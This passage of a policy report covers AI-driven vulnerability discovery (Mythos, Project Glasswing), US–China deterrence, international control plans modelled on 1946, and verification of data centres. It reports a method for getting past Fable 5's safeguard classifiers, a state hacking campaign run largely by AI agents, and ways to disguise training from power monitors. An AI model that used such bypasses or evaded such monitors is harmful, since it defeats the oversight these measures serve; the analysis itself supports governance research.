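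In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, which tested how much of a cyber defender's work AI could do. Seven teams' systems searched software in which the organizers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. DARPA arranged for the teams to publish their systems so that anyone could use them to defend their own code, but anyone could also use them to find flaws in other people's code.

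### What Claude Mythos found

Eight months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It was a general model whose hacking ability came from its skill at programming and reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company didn't release the model to the public because it didn't yet have safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. It also expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon. So it gave early access to companies whose software many others depend on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to over 40 more organizations, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

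One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine that ran it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Mythos also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

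The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read:

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Findings that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Of those, real | 1,587 |
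| Of those, real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Known to be fixed | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked findings were real, but maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Many reports were recent, and some fixes may have gone uncounted, but several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The company therefore knew of roughly 1,280 serious flaws for which it had seen no fix, and a government that obtained that list could have used it to break into computers worldwide.

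A rival would want to know that the holder of a list of unfixed flaws uses it only for repairs. Anthropic offered some evidence by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text, for many of the flaws on its list. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw, anyone can confirm that they match and that the company knew of the flaw when it published the hash. This shows that Anthropic eventually disclosed what it had listed, but it can't show that nobody kept other flaws off the list to use later.

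### How Beijing read it

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates a complaint by China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC. Chinese banks and power companies use much of the same open-source software as everyone else, but Project Glasswing gave Chinese security companies neither the list of flaws nor help fixing them. The analysts are partly right. Glasswing's members hear of flaws earlier and can scan their own private code, but a published fix for Linux protects a Chinese server as well as an American one once the owner installs it. An anonymous cybersecurity researcher told a Chinese technology outlet that it made sense to give defenders a head start.

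In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials saw models like Mythos as possible offensive weapons and wondered why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi's visit*. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that Mythos and an OpenAI model were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not allege that anyone had used them against China. OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns* reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and wanted China to build its own. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, also compared advanced AI models to nuclear weapons,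 according to OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

The reported response was much milder than these comparisons suggest. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a fuller Ukrainian account of the Bloomberg story, reports that Beijing planned no immediate action against Anthropic. Officials were considering sanctions or a trade blacklist, but only if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. This is some evidence that rivals will tolerate a model that frightens them if it is well short of superintelligence, but the evidence is weak because officials planning secret sabotage probably wouldn't tell a reporter.

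Each side also has reason to suspect the other. According to CFR's *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used an earlier Claude model against more than 30 organizations in 2025, and AI agents carried out up to 90% of the attack on their own.

Attackers may not need a model like Mythos. According to Anthropic, many publicly available models already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The company therefore also recommends basic precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which help even when a fix arrives late. The wide availability of such models is a good reason to tolerate defensive AI, since criminals would ignore a ban that defenders obeyed.

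### The order of June 2026

Washington also had trouble separating defence from attack. On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, in which smaller AI systems called classifiers block risky requests. A few trusted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either version. The company couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both versions for everyone, including defenders. Lawfare describes the ban as the government's first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

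Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that their findings made the White House worry about Chinese access to Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every older model the company tested could do the same.

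That account comes from a company that wanted its product back, and the government's letter gave no details to compare it with. But if the account is accurate, the request that alarmed the government was one that defenders make every day, and an attacker who had obtained someone else's code could make it in exactly the same words.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Meanwhile, Washington had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

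In October, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives security professionals more access if they can show who they are and what they do. Defenders and attackers make the same requests, so checking the user is sensible, but it does nothing to reassure a foreign government, which may fear the approved users most of all. The American government needed more than two weeks to settle this with a developer that was cooperating. A rival without access to the requests or the users would find it much harder.

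### Stronger locks and weaker threats

Defensive AI also makes deterrence by sabotage harder, because sabotage works only if rivals can break into each other's systems. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a state could spy on most AI companies with just one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a messaging program. Mythos and its successors are good at finding such flaws. Apple was among the first to use Mythos, which could help it fix flaws in the iPhone before rivals exploit them.

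Suppose a spy agency has ten secret ways into a laboratory, and the defenders' AI has an 80% chance of finding and closing each one. If the chances are independent, the AI closes all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the agency still has a way in 89% of the time. If the chance rises to 95%, the AI closes all ten 60% of the time. Sabotage could therefore stay easy through years of improving security and then suddenly become hard. The agency would also look for new flaws, but if it found none, it would have lost its less escalatory options and might turn to missiles.

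Hendrycks and colleagues advise companies to protect their models from terrorists and ideological insiders but not to aim for security that could keep out a superpower. They doubt such security is achievable. It would take years and probably mean removing the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. They also want states to agree not to fortify data centres, since rivals could see even a rumour of fortification as preparation for a bid for dominance.

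Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not pursue "cybersecurity level 5", the top of a RAND scale, which means security that could withstand the most capable states' best efforts. With weaker security, rivals could see more of what a laboratory was doing and stop a project by hacking it instead of bombing it. He adds that people who would prefer the United States to race ahead should harden data centres early.

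Thieves can also exploit security flaws that a state leaves unfixed so that a rival can sabotage its AI projects. A flaw that lets Chinese intelligence corrupt a training run may let a criminal gang copy the finished model. Chinese intelligence might also choose to copy the model rather than corrupt the run, and then two states would have the dangerous model instead of none.

Some security measures make theft harder without preventing sabotage. If a building's outgoing traffic were capped at 10 megabits a second, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take more than nine days instead of 13 minutes, and someone might notice the theft in progress. The cap would not protect the cooling system or the power supply. States that wanted to preserve the threat of sabotage could encourage measures like this one, although a laboratory that serves customers couldn't apply such a tight cap everywhere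 because it has to send out a lot of data.

### How good is the missile-defence comparison?

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to support their advice against fortification. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's long-range missiles to two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. Two years later they reduced the limit to one site each.

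Rivals may have reason to ban even a purely defensive weapon, because it can mainly help the side that strikes first. Suppose a country with 1,000 warheads loses 900 of them in a surprise attack and fires the other 100 in retaliation. If its enemy has a defence that can stop 90 warheads, only 10 arrive. The same defence would be almost useless against a full attack, since 910 of the 1,000 warheads would get through. Each side might therefore fear that the other was building the defence so that it could strike first.

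The comparison works well for bunkers and anti-missile batteries around data centres. Neither does much to stop a hacker, so states could give them up with little loss of security and use satellites to check that others had done the same. The comparison works badly for information security, because leaving an American city without missile defences didn't give the Soviet Union any American warheads, but poor security at an AI laboratory may let others steal its model. Satellites also can't show whether a company has updated its phones.

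The treaty also left cities exposed, but both superpowers kept their missiles sheltered in silos and submarines, so neither could hope to win by destroying the other's missiles first. MAIM would leave the AI project itself exposed, which is closer to parking missiles in the open. That tempts a rival to attack before the owner can protect the project. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that they want dangerous projects to be easy to stop, but if every laboratory has weak security, harmless projects are just as easy to attack.

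The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted protection from smaller states such as North Korea. A limit on laboratory security would face the same pressure from the start, since criminals are already trying to break in. An agreement to keep information security weak would therefore be harmful and probably wouldn't last, but an agreement not to fortify data centres is worth seeking.

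### Military AI that rivals already live with

Lonergan lists military uses of AI that range from routine office work to autonomous manoeuvre and target selection. Rivals fear some of these uses more than others. The verdicts in this table are rough and apply to peacetime, since any of these systems may be attacked in a war.

| Use of AI | Do rivals live with it? | Could it weaken nuclear retaliation? |
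|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Yes | Hardly |
| Intelligence analysis | Yes, though they hide what they can | If it follows nuclear forces |
| Drones | Yes | If they can reach launchers or submarines |
| Missile defence | Yes, with protests | If there are enough interceptors |
| Tracking of nuclear forces | Uneasily, while it works poorly | Yes, directly |
| Nuclear command | If people decide on any launch | Not by itself, but it could start a war by mistake |

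The first three are already common. AI reportedly helped American forces choose targets in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Remler writes that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, which could shift the balance in a conflict over Taiwan. Neither the United States nor China treats the other's ordinary military software as a reason for sabotage, perhaps because both have a lot of it and none of it seems likely to bring a quick victory over a nuclear power.

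Intelligence analysis can become more dangerous even if the software stays the same. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Chinese company, MizarVision, that claims to have tracked American aircraft carriers' refuelling and to follow American medium-range missiles in Asia "in real time". These claims are promotional, but speed matters a great deal in finding missiles on trucks, which Russia and China use for part of their nuclear forces. An hour after a satellite photographs a truck that drives at 50 km/h, the truck can be anywhere within 50 km, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area is only about 55 square kilometres.

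AI shortens the time between taking a satellite photograph and identifying what is in it, and a program that finds fuel tankers can be retrained to find missile launchers. Finding launchers still requires a new photograph every few minutes, which takes many satellites. Rivals can count these, so a limit on the number of satellites or how they are used would be easier to verify than a limit on the software.

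Missile defence also combines hidden software with visible hardware. If an interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting a warhead, four fired independently will stop it 94% of the time. If AI gets better at telling warheads from decoys and raises that chance to 80%, two interceptors will stop it 96% of the time. The United States has had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles. With the better software, they could take on 22 warheads instead of 11, and satellite images wouldn't show the change. But Russia has well over a thousand warheads ready for use, so a rival should worry more about the number of interceptors than about the software that aims them.

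### Human control and the Chinese ship

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither side can check that the other complies, but this promise is easier to believe than most, because a government that let a machine launch its missiles would endanger itself. The statement covers only the decision, so AI may still scan for incoming missiles and recommend a response. A leader with ten minutes to decide would depend heavily on the program's output. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could also generate elaborate deceptions to confuse an enemy.

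According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would go much further than the 2024 statement because it would also apply to drones and conventional targeting. However, neither government included it in its written account of the talks, and "involved" could mean very little.

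Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described on CNN an incident from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. American forces received a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and they prepared to intercept the ship. The report was false, and an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce it. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

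Biddle's (2026) commentary for The Intercept, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes well beyond the evidence in treating this as a near miss that could have led to human extinction. The story rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, and boarding a ship is not itself a war, though China might have responded with force. It is also unclear how much the model contributed to the mistake. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the false identification to the analyst.

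People were involved throughout, from the person who produced the report to the commanders who believed it and whoever caught the error in time. American forces could have boarded the ship without breaking the agreement that Bessent described. An analyst could make the same kind of mistake about a data centre, and far fewer people might check the evidence before a covert cyberattack on it began.

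## International authorization, from the 1946 atomic plan to joint AI projects

If states can't reliably tell a rival's harmless AI work from the dangerous kind, they could forbid every country to do the dangerous kind alone and give it to an international body. American officials proposed this for atomic energy in 1946. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for a plan. The experts believed that inspectors could never enforce a promise not to build bombs while each nation ran its own uranium plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own and run all dangerous operations and leave the rest to nations and companies.

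### How the 1946 report drew its line

Oppenheimer's group called an activity dangerous if it helped solve any of three problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning either one into a weapon. A plant also counted as dangerous if minor changes would let it make bomb material, so the definition accounted for breakout time.

| Activity | Who could do it | Reason |
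|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | Anyone | Useless for bombs |
| Small research reactors | Nations, under licence | Too little material, even from a dozen reactors |
| Power reactors with "denatured" fuel | Nations, under licence and supervision | Two or three years from diversion to a few bombs |
| Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production | The Authority only | They supply bomb material |
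| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | It leads directly to weapons |

The experts could have given the Authority a monopoly on all atomic work, but they thought this would be so hard to live under that it would lose public support. They also wanted outside scientists to keep the Authority from becoming too inward-looking.

The best idea in the 1946 atomic plan was probably to ignore motives. Under a ban on all national uranium mines, inspectors who find a mine need not ask what the uranium is for, according to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's chapter on the Authority's functions. An AI authority would have the same advantage if it alone could train models above some size.

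The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, however. Fuel for the licensed power reactors had to come from the Authority's own plants, and the experts estimated that each kilowatt of safe power would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor. AI has a similar dependence, because everyday chatbots are products of frontier training runs. An authority that let nations run models but not train them would have to train those models itself or let them become outdated.

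The experts also warned that the line between safe and dangerous work "will not stay fixed". They wanted the Authority to do its own weapons research so that it would be the first to know when the line had to move. The same requirement would be a problem for AI, because a body that had to stay ahead of everyone else would have to build the systems that states fear.

### Why denaturing failed

Engineers denature bomb material by mixing in another isotope of the same element that spoils the explosion. The two isotopes behave the same way chemically, so a cheat would need something like the enormous enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate them.

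Newspapers made too much of denaturing. In a statement that the State Department (1946) released twelve days after the report, Oppenheimer and eleven colleagues explained that denaturing alone could not make a control system safe. They said that building and using the separation plants would probably take one to three years, but that it would be unwise to count on even one year if a state might already have such plants.

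Denaturing proved less effective than expected in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that it was not technically possible as the plan described it. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* confirms that the United States successfully tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. Denaturing works better for uranium, since nobody can make a practical bomb from 5% enriched fuel, but modern centrifuges can enrich such fuel to weapons grade far faster than Oak Ridge could have.

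If an AI authority applied the same idea and leased models to nations after removing their dangerous abilities, further training could restore those abilities, usually with far less computing power than it took to build the model.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the division between safe and dangerous work but was much tougher on violators. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. The five permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to protect a violator. Baruch wanted a fast response because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had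 prepared in secret. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went well beyond what Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

The order of the steps mattered at least as much. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have withdrawn partway through after giving up very little.

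Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. According to a secret cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), he wanted states to ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, while a committee worked out how to police the ban. Each state would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would stay. In August, Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that inspection could never guarantee peace.

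The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, describes how the plan ended. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned it as a device for preserving the American monopoly. In December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The vote also shows why Moscow wanted to keep its veto, since it could expect to lose most votes in an authority run by majority rule.

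Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless anyway, because the only real penalty for a great power would have been the threat of war. They also find that both governments had come to use the talks largely for propaganda. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. So the failure is weak evidence about whether the plan would have worked between governments that wanted it.

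The 1946 atomic plan suggests that a joint AI project could fail over who gives up what first. If American companies kept their best models until the last stage while China opened its data centres in the first, Beijing would have the same objection Molotov had to that plan. AI also adds difficulties that atomic energy didn't have. Private companies develop it, much of the economy already uses it, and Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being strategically useful. By contrast, a state that can already retaliate with nuclear weapons gains much less from building more of them.

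Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted measures may be far more feasible than a monopoly. One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than the Baruch Plan proposed. Hendrycks and colleagues also prefer the agency to the Baruch Plan as a model for AI. But partial measures leave the most dangerous work under national control, which Oppenheimer's group wanted to avoid.

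### Four ideas for AI

Hendrycks and colleagues end *Superintelligence Strategy* with the hope that, during a period of economic growth and détente, states could begin a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion". The states would accept little risk and negotiate how to share the benefits. The passage does not specify which states would take part, what votes they would have or who would hold the models. Elsewhere they count an international AI laboratory as a variant of the monopoly strategy, which they reject. The two positions are compatible if supervised recursion begins only after rivals have stopped fearing one another, but in that case states could not use it to end that fear.

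Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis want to create the international laboratory immediately. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), they propose a single secure facility that would be the only place in the world legally allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computing power. *Taking control* (2023) adds that MAGIC would distribute the benefits of safe AI around the world and help to prevent illegal development. MAGIC is close to the 1946 plan, except that Oppenheimer's group wanted to spread the dangerous plants over many countries.

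Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar (2025) cite Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, as evidence that many countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, to the benefit of both the United States and its allies. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964, with votes in proportion to their investment. The United States began with about 61% of the vote, but major decisions also needed some support from other members, and a later agreement capped any member's share at 40%. The members owned the satellites jointly, while each country kept its own ground stations. In an AI version, the consortium might own the models and each member might control how its own citizens used them.

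In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably. Neither condition addresses rivalry between states. An American superintelligence would frighten China just as much even if scientists agreed that it was controllable and Americans wanted it.

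| Design | Members | Who decides | Who holds the technology | Who benefits | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 report | United Nations members | The Authority, under a UN body | The Authority, at plants in many countries | Nations get power and lease material | Dangerous work is illegal |
| Supervised recursion | Several states, unnamed | Unspecified | Unspecified | States negotiate shares | Their own recursions presumably remain targets |
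| MAGIC | States that sign | Members collectively | One secure facility | The whole world | Large training runs are illegal |
| Intelsat | 11 countries, later over 140 | Members, by investment | Members jointly | Users and investors | Could buy the service or build their own |
| 2025 statement | No organization | Scientists and the public | Nobody, until the ban ends | Unspecified | The ban covers everyone |

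Intelsat's voting rule would be hard to transfer to a project that included China. The country that contributed the most chips would have the most votes. That would currently be the United States, so China would be joining an American project as a minority shareholder. Equal vetoes, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would avoid this, but either side could then block any decision.

### One authorization, step by step

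The 1946 report describes how a nation would get a research reactor. It would submit the design, receive approval and advice, and lease the fuel. The Authority's scientists would then visit as both colleagues and inspectors. Here is how five countries, including the United States and China, might adapt this for a supervised recursion:

1. The countries apply together, naming the site, the chips and the model they will start from.
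2. They declare the scope, such as 50,000 H100-equivalents, 10²⁶ FLOPs of training, and research on AI but not on weapons or hacking.
3. Reviewers estimate the chance of losing control and approve the project, change it or refuse it.
4. Scientists from all five countries work at the site and can read the agents' records.
5. The project stops before each new generation of models, and at any sign of danger listed in advance.
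6. Each country holds part of an off-switch.
7. The countries decide whether to release the finished model, and to whom.

Inspectors can check compliance with the declared scope partly by measuring the computation used for training. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 50,000 chips would take about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOPs, so training on them continuously for three months would break the rules whatever the purpose. But agents can also do research without training a large model, so the scientists would have to check the agents' tasks as well.

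The review may be impossible to pass. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton decided that the chance of igniting the atmosphere had to be below three in a million, and Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar risk tolerance for AI. Physicists could calculate the danger from known laws, but AI reviewers would depend mostly on tests. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below three in a million, they would need about a million independent trials without a failure. But running the later stages of a recursion even once means taking the risk that the test is supposed to measure. Strict reviewers would have to refuse, and the authorization requirement would amount to a ban until someone found a better kind of evidence.

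How well a halt rule works depends on how many countries must agree to stop. Suppose five countries review a project, and at each review every country independently has an 80% chance of noticing a real danger and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If any one country can halt the project, all five miss a danger only 0.03% of the time, but they stop a harmless project at 23% of reviews. If three must agree, false halts fall to about 0.1% of reviews, but 6% of dangers get through. A single country should probably be able to stop the work, because a false halt causes delay while a missed danger could be catastrophic. However, a country could also stop it out of spite or to win a concession elsewhere.

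A veto over the next step only lets a country slow everyone down, itself included. Baruch opposed a different kind, a veto over punishment, which a country could use to protect its own cheating.

The off-switch would enforce the halt. Chips could be built to run only while they receive fresh electronic permission, say every hour, from all five countries. A country that lost confidence in the project could stop it by withholding permission, without a cyberattack or a missile. MAIM gives rivals this power too, but here everyone would have agreed to it. Members would have to trust the chips, though, and China would have reason to worry about back doors in American designs. The switch also couldn't stop a copy of the model from running on ordinary chips elsewhere.

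Releasing the model raises the question of custody again. If every member receives a copy, none can be cut off, but nobody can recall the copies if the model proves dangerous. If the model stays at the site and members use it over a network, it is easy to withdraw, but whoever controls the site can easily blackmail the other members by threatening to cut off their access.

### A member that leaves, a host that seizes, a power left out

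One of the five countries could learn what it wanted and leave. If the project had found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, that country could train its own ten times as fast on the chips it already had. MIRI's draft requires a state that leaves to surrender its large clusters, which is sensible because the other members can't take back what it has learned. But a superpower seems unlikely to comply after a quarrel serious enough to make it leave.

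The project could keep its best methods from most of the staff, but scientists who don't understand the methods can't judge whether they are dangerous. If all five countries learn the same things, a country that leaves gains no lead over the others. But if the project collapsed, all five would race with better methods than they had before, which could be worse than having had no joint project.

Oppenheimer's group worried more that a host country would seize the plants on its territory. They thought UN guards could offer little more than token resistance to the host's army. In their chapter on the Authority's organization, they relied instead on spreading plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a "strategic balance", so that if one nation seized the facilities on its territory, other countries would have similar ones. The seizure would give other countries an unmistakable warning, and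 the host would still need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

The balance could work for AI chips. With three equal sites in three countries, a host that seized one would have a third of the chips, leaving two thirds with the other two hosts. But the year of warning would disappear, because the host could start using a seized model the same day. Encrypting the model and dividing the key among the members would help protect it in storage, but the chips have to read the parameters to run the model, and a skilled host might extract them then.

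MAGIC's single facility would be more vulnerable to seizure by its host, which could take everything at once. Members could put it in a small neutral country with few chips of its own and little ability to exploit what it seized, but that country couldn't defend the site against a great power.

A state outside the project might fear it however well it was run. A joint US-Chinese project might worry Russia slightly less than a purely American one, because neither owner could use the system against Russia without the other's consent. But the two could still agree to do so. The members' promises not to attack the project would not bind Russia, and Russia would have no share to lose by sabotaging it. If three outside powers each had an independent 20% chance of sabotaging the project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 49%.

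The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat and launched a rival organization, Intersputnik, in 1971. This did little harm because two satellite networks can coexist, whereas states running separate recursions would be racing each other. The members could offer Russia a seat, but Russia could then halt the project whenever it wanted something. They would give up less by offering guaranteed use of the finished system and allowing observers at the site. That might satisfy a government that feared falling behind economically, but probably not one that feared for its nuclear deterrent.

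### What governments have agreed by late 2026

As of early December 2026, no existing or proposed international arrangement authorizes an AI project or exempts one from attack. The United States and China have the most concrete arrangement. The American account of Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, which Lonergan quotes, describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The vaguer Chinese account says that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control. Lonergan classes these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. The channel might help if a joint or national project went wrong, but states cannot use it to apply for approval.

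Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. A guardrail could be anything from a hotline to a limit on training, so no laboratory can tell from the phrase whether its work is safe from sabotage.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Disclosure and independent checks would be useful parts of any future authorization. Russia belongs to the G20, so these talks could include it, while an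 American-Chinese project might not.

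## Inspecting data centres: could a site be certified as non-threatening?

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents and says it uses them only to answer customers' questions. A rival state wants evidence before it agrees to leave the site alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work ran, that it met the rules' requirements, that the chips did nothing else, and that the owner has no chips hidden elsewhere.

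They describe six layers of verification, each of which might eventually be sufficient on its own: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The table also includes simple chip counts and shows roughly how ready each method is.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness in late 2026 |
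|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | How much the site could compute | What the chips are doing | Counting is simple; remote location checks are in development |
| Power measurement | Whether chips follow the pattern of training | Well-disguised training, and the purpose of inference | Tests on single chips and in simulations |
| Network taps | Whether data moves as it does in training | Work that fits on a few servers | Early designs |
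| Logs and re-run samples | That the logged work really ran | Work left out of the logs | The parts exist, but no complete system |
| On-chip attestation | What a chip ran, or how much | A flaw or back door in the chip | Some features on sale, not yet secure enough against a state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secrets that instruments miss | Small, loyal conspiracies | Could start now |
| Intelligence | Hidden sites, false declarations | Anything well concealed | Already in use |

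Counting the chips is the easiest step. Inspectors can walk through the halls and compare serial numbers with sales records. Between visits, they could send each chip a coded request and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond is at most 100 km away. This check would detect a chip shipped abroad, but not one moved across town.

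### What the power supply gives away

A chip draws power differently when it trains a model, because only training works backwards through the model and then updates its parameters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models. The update step was the clearest sign of training, because it causes a brief dip in power.

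An owner with something to hide would disguise the training. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, testing detection software on each one after it had learned only from the other three. The software caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth mixes decoy inference with small updates to a few parameters, and the software caught only 48–88% of that training, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

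Chips already report their own power use, temperature and memory use, so inspectors might not need probes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to identify training on nine types of chip with 98.2% accuracy, though this fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads. However, the readings pass through the owner's software, which could replace them with readings recorded during permitted use. The method therefore depends on tamper-proof hardware.

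Inspectors can also flag anything that doesn't look like permitted work, so they don't have to guess the next disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that does this on one chip. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. But a large training run keeps thousands of chips working in sync, so inspectors could respond only when many chips raise alarms together.

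The weak point is the reference recording. If the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors are making it, the monitor learns to accept training. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work completely hid one form of disguised training. The alarm still went off for ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training job would not have detected the tampering.

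A single meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install than 100,000 probes. Chips that train together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid 13% of runs for a whole day, but in a small experiment it took 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

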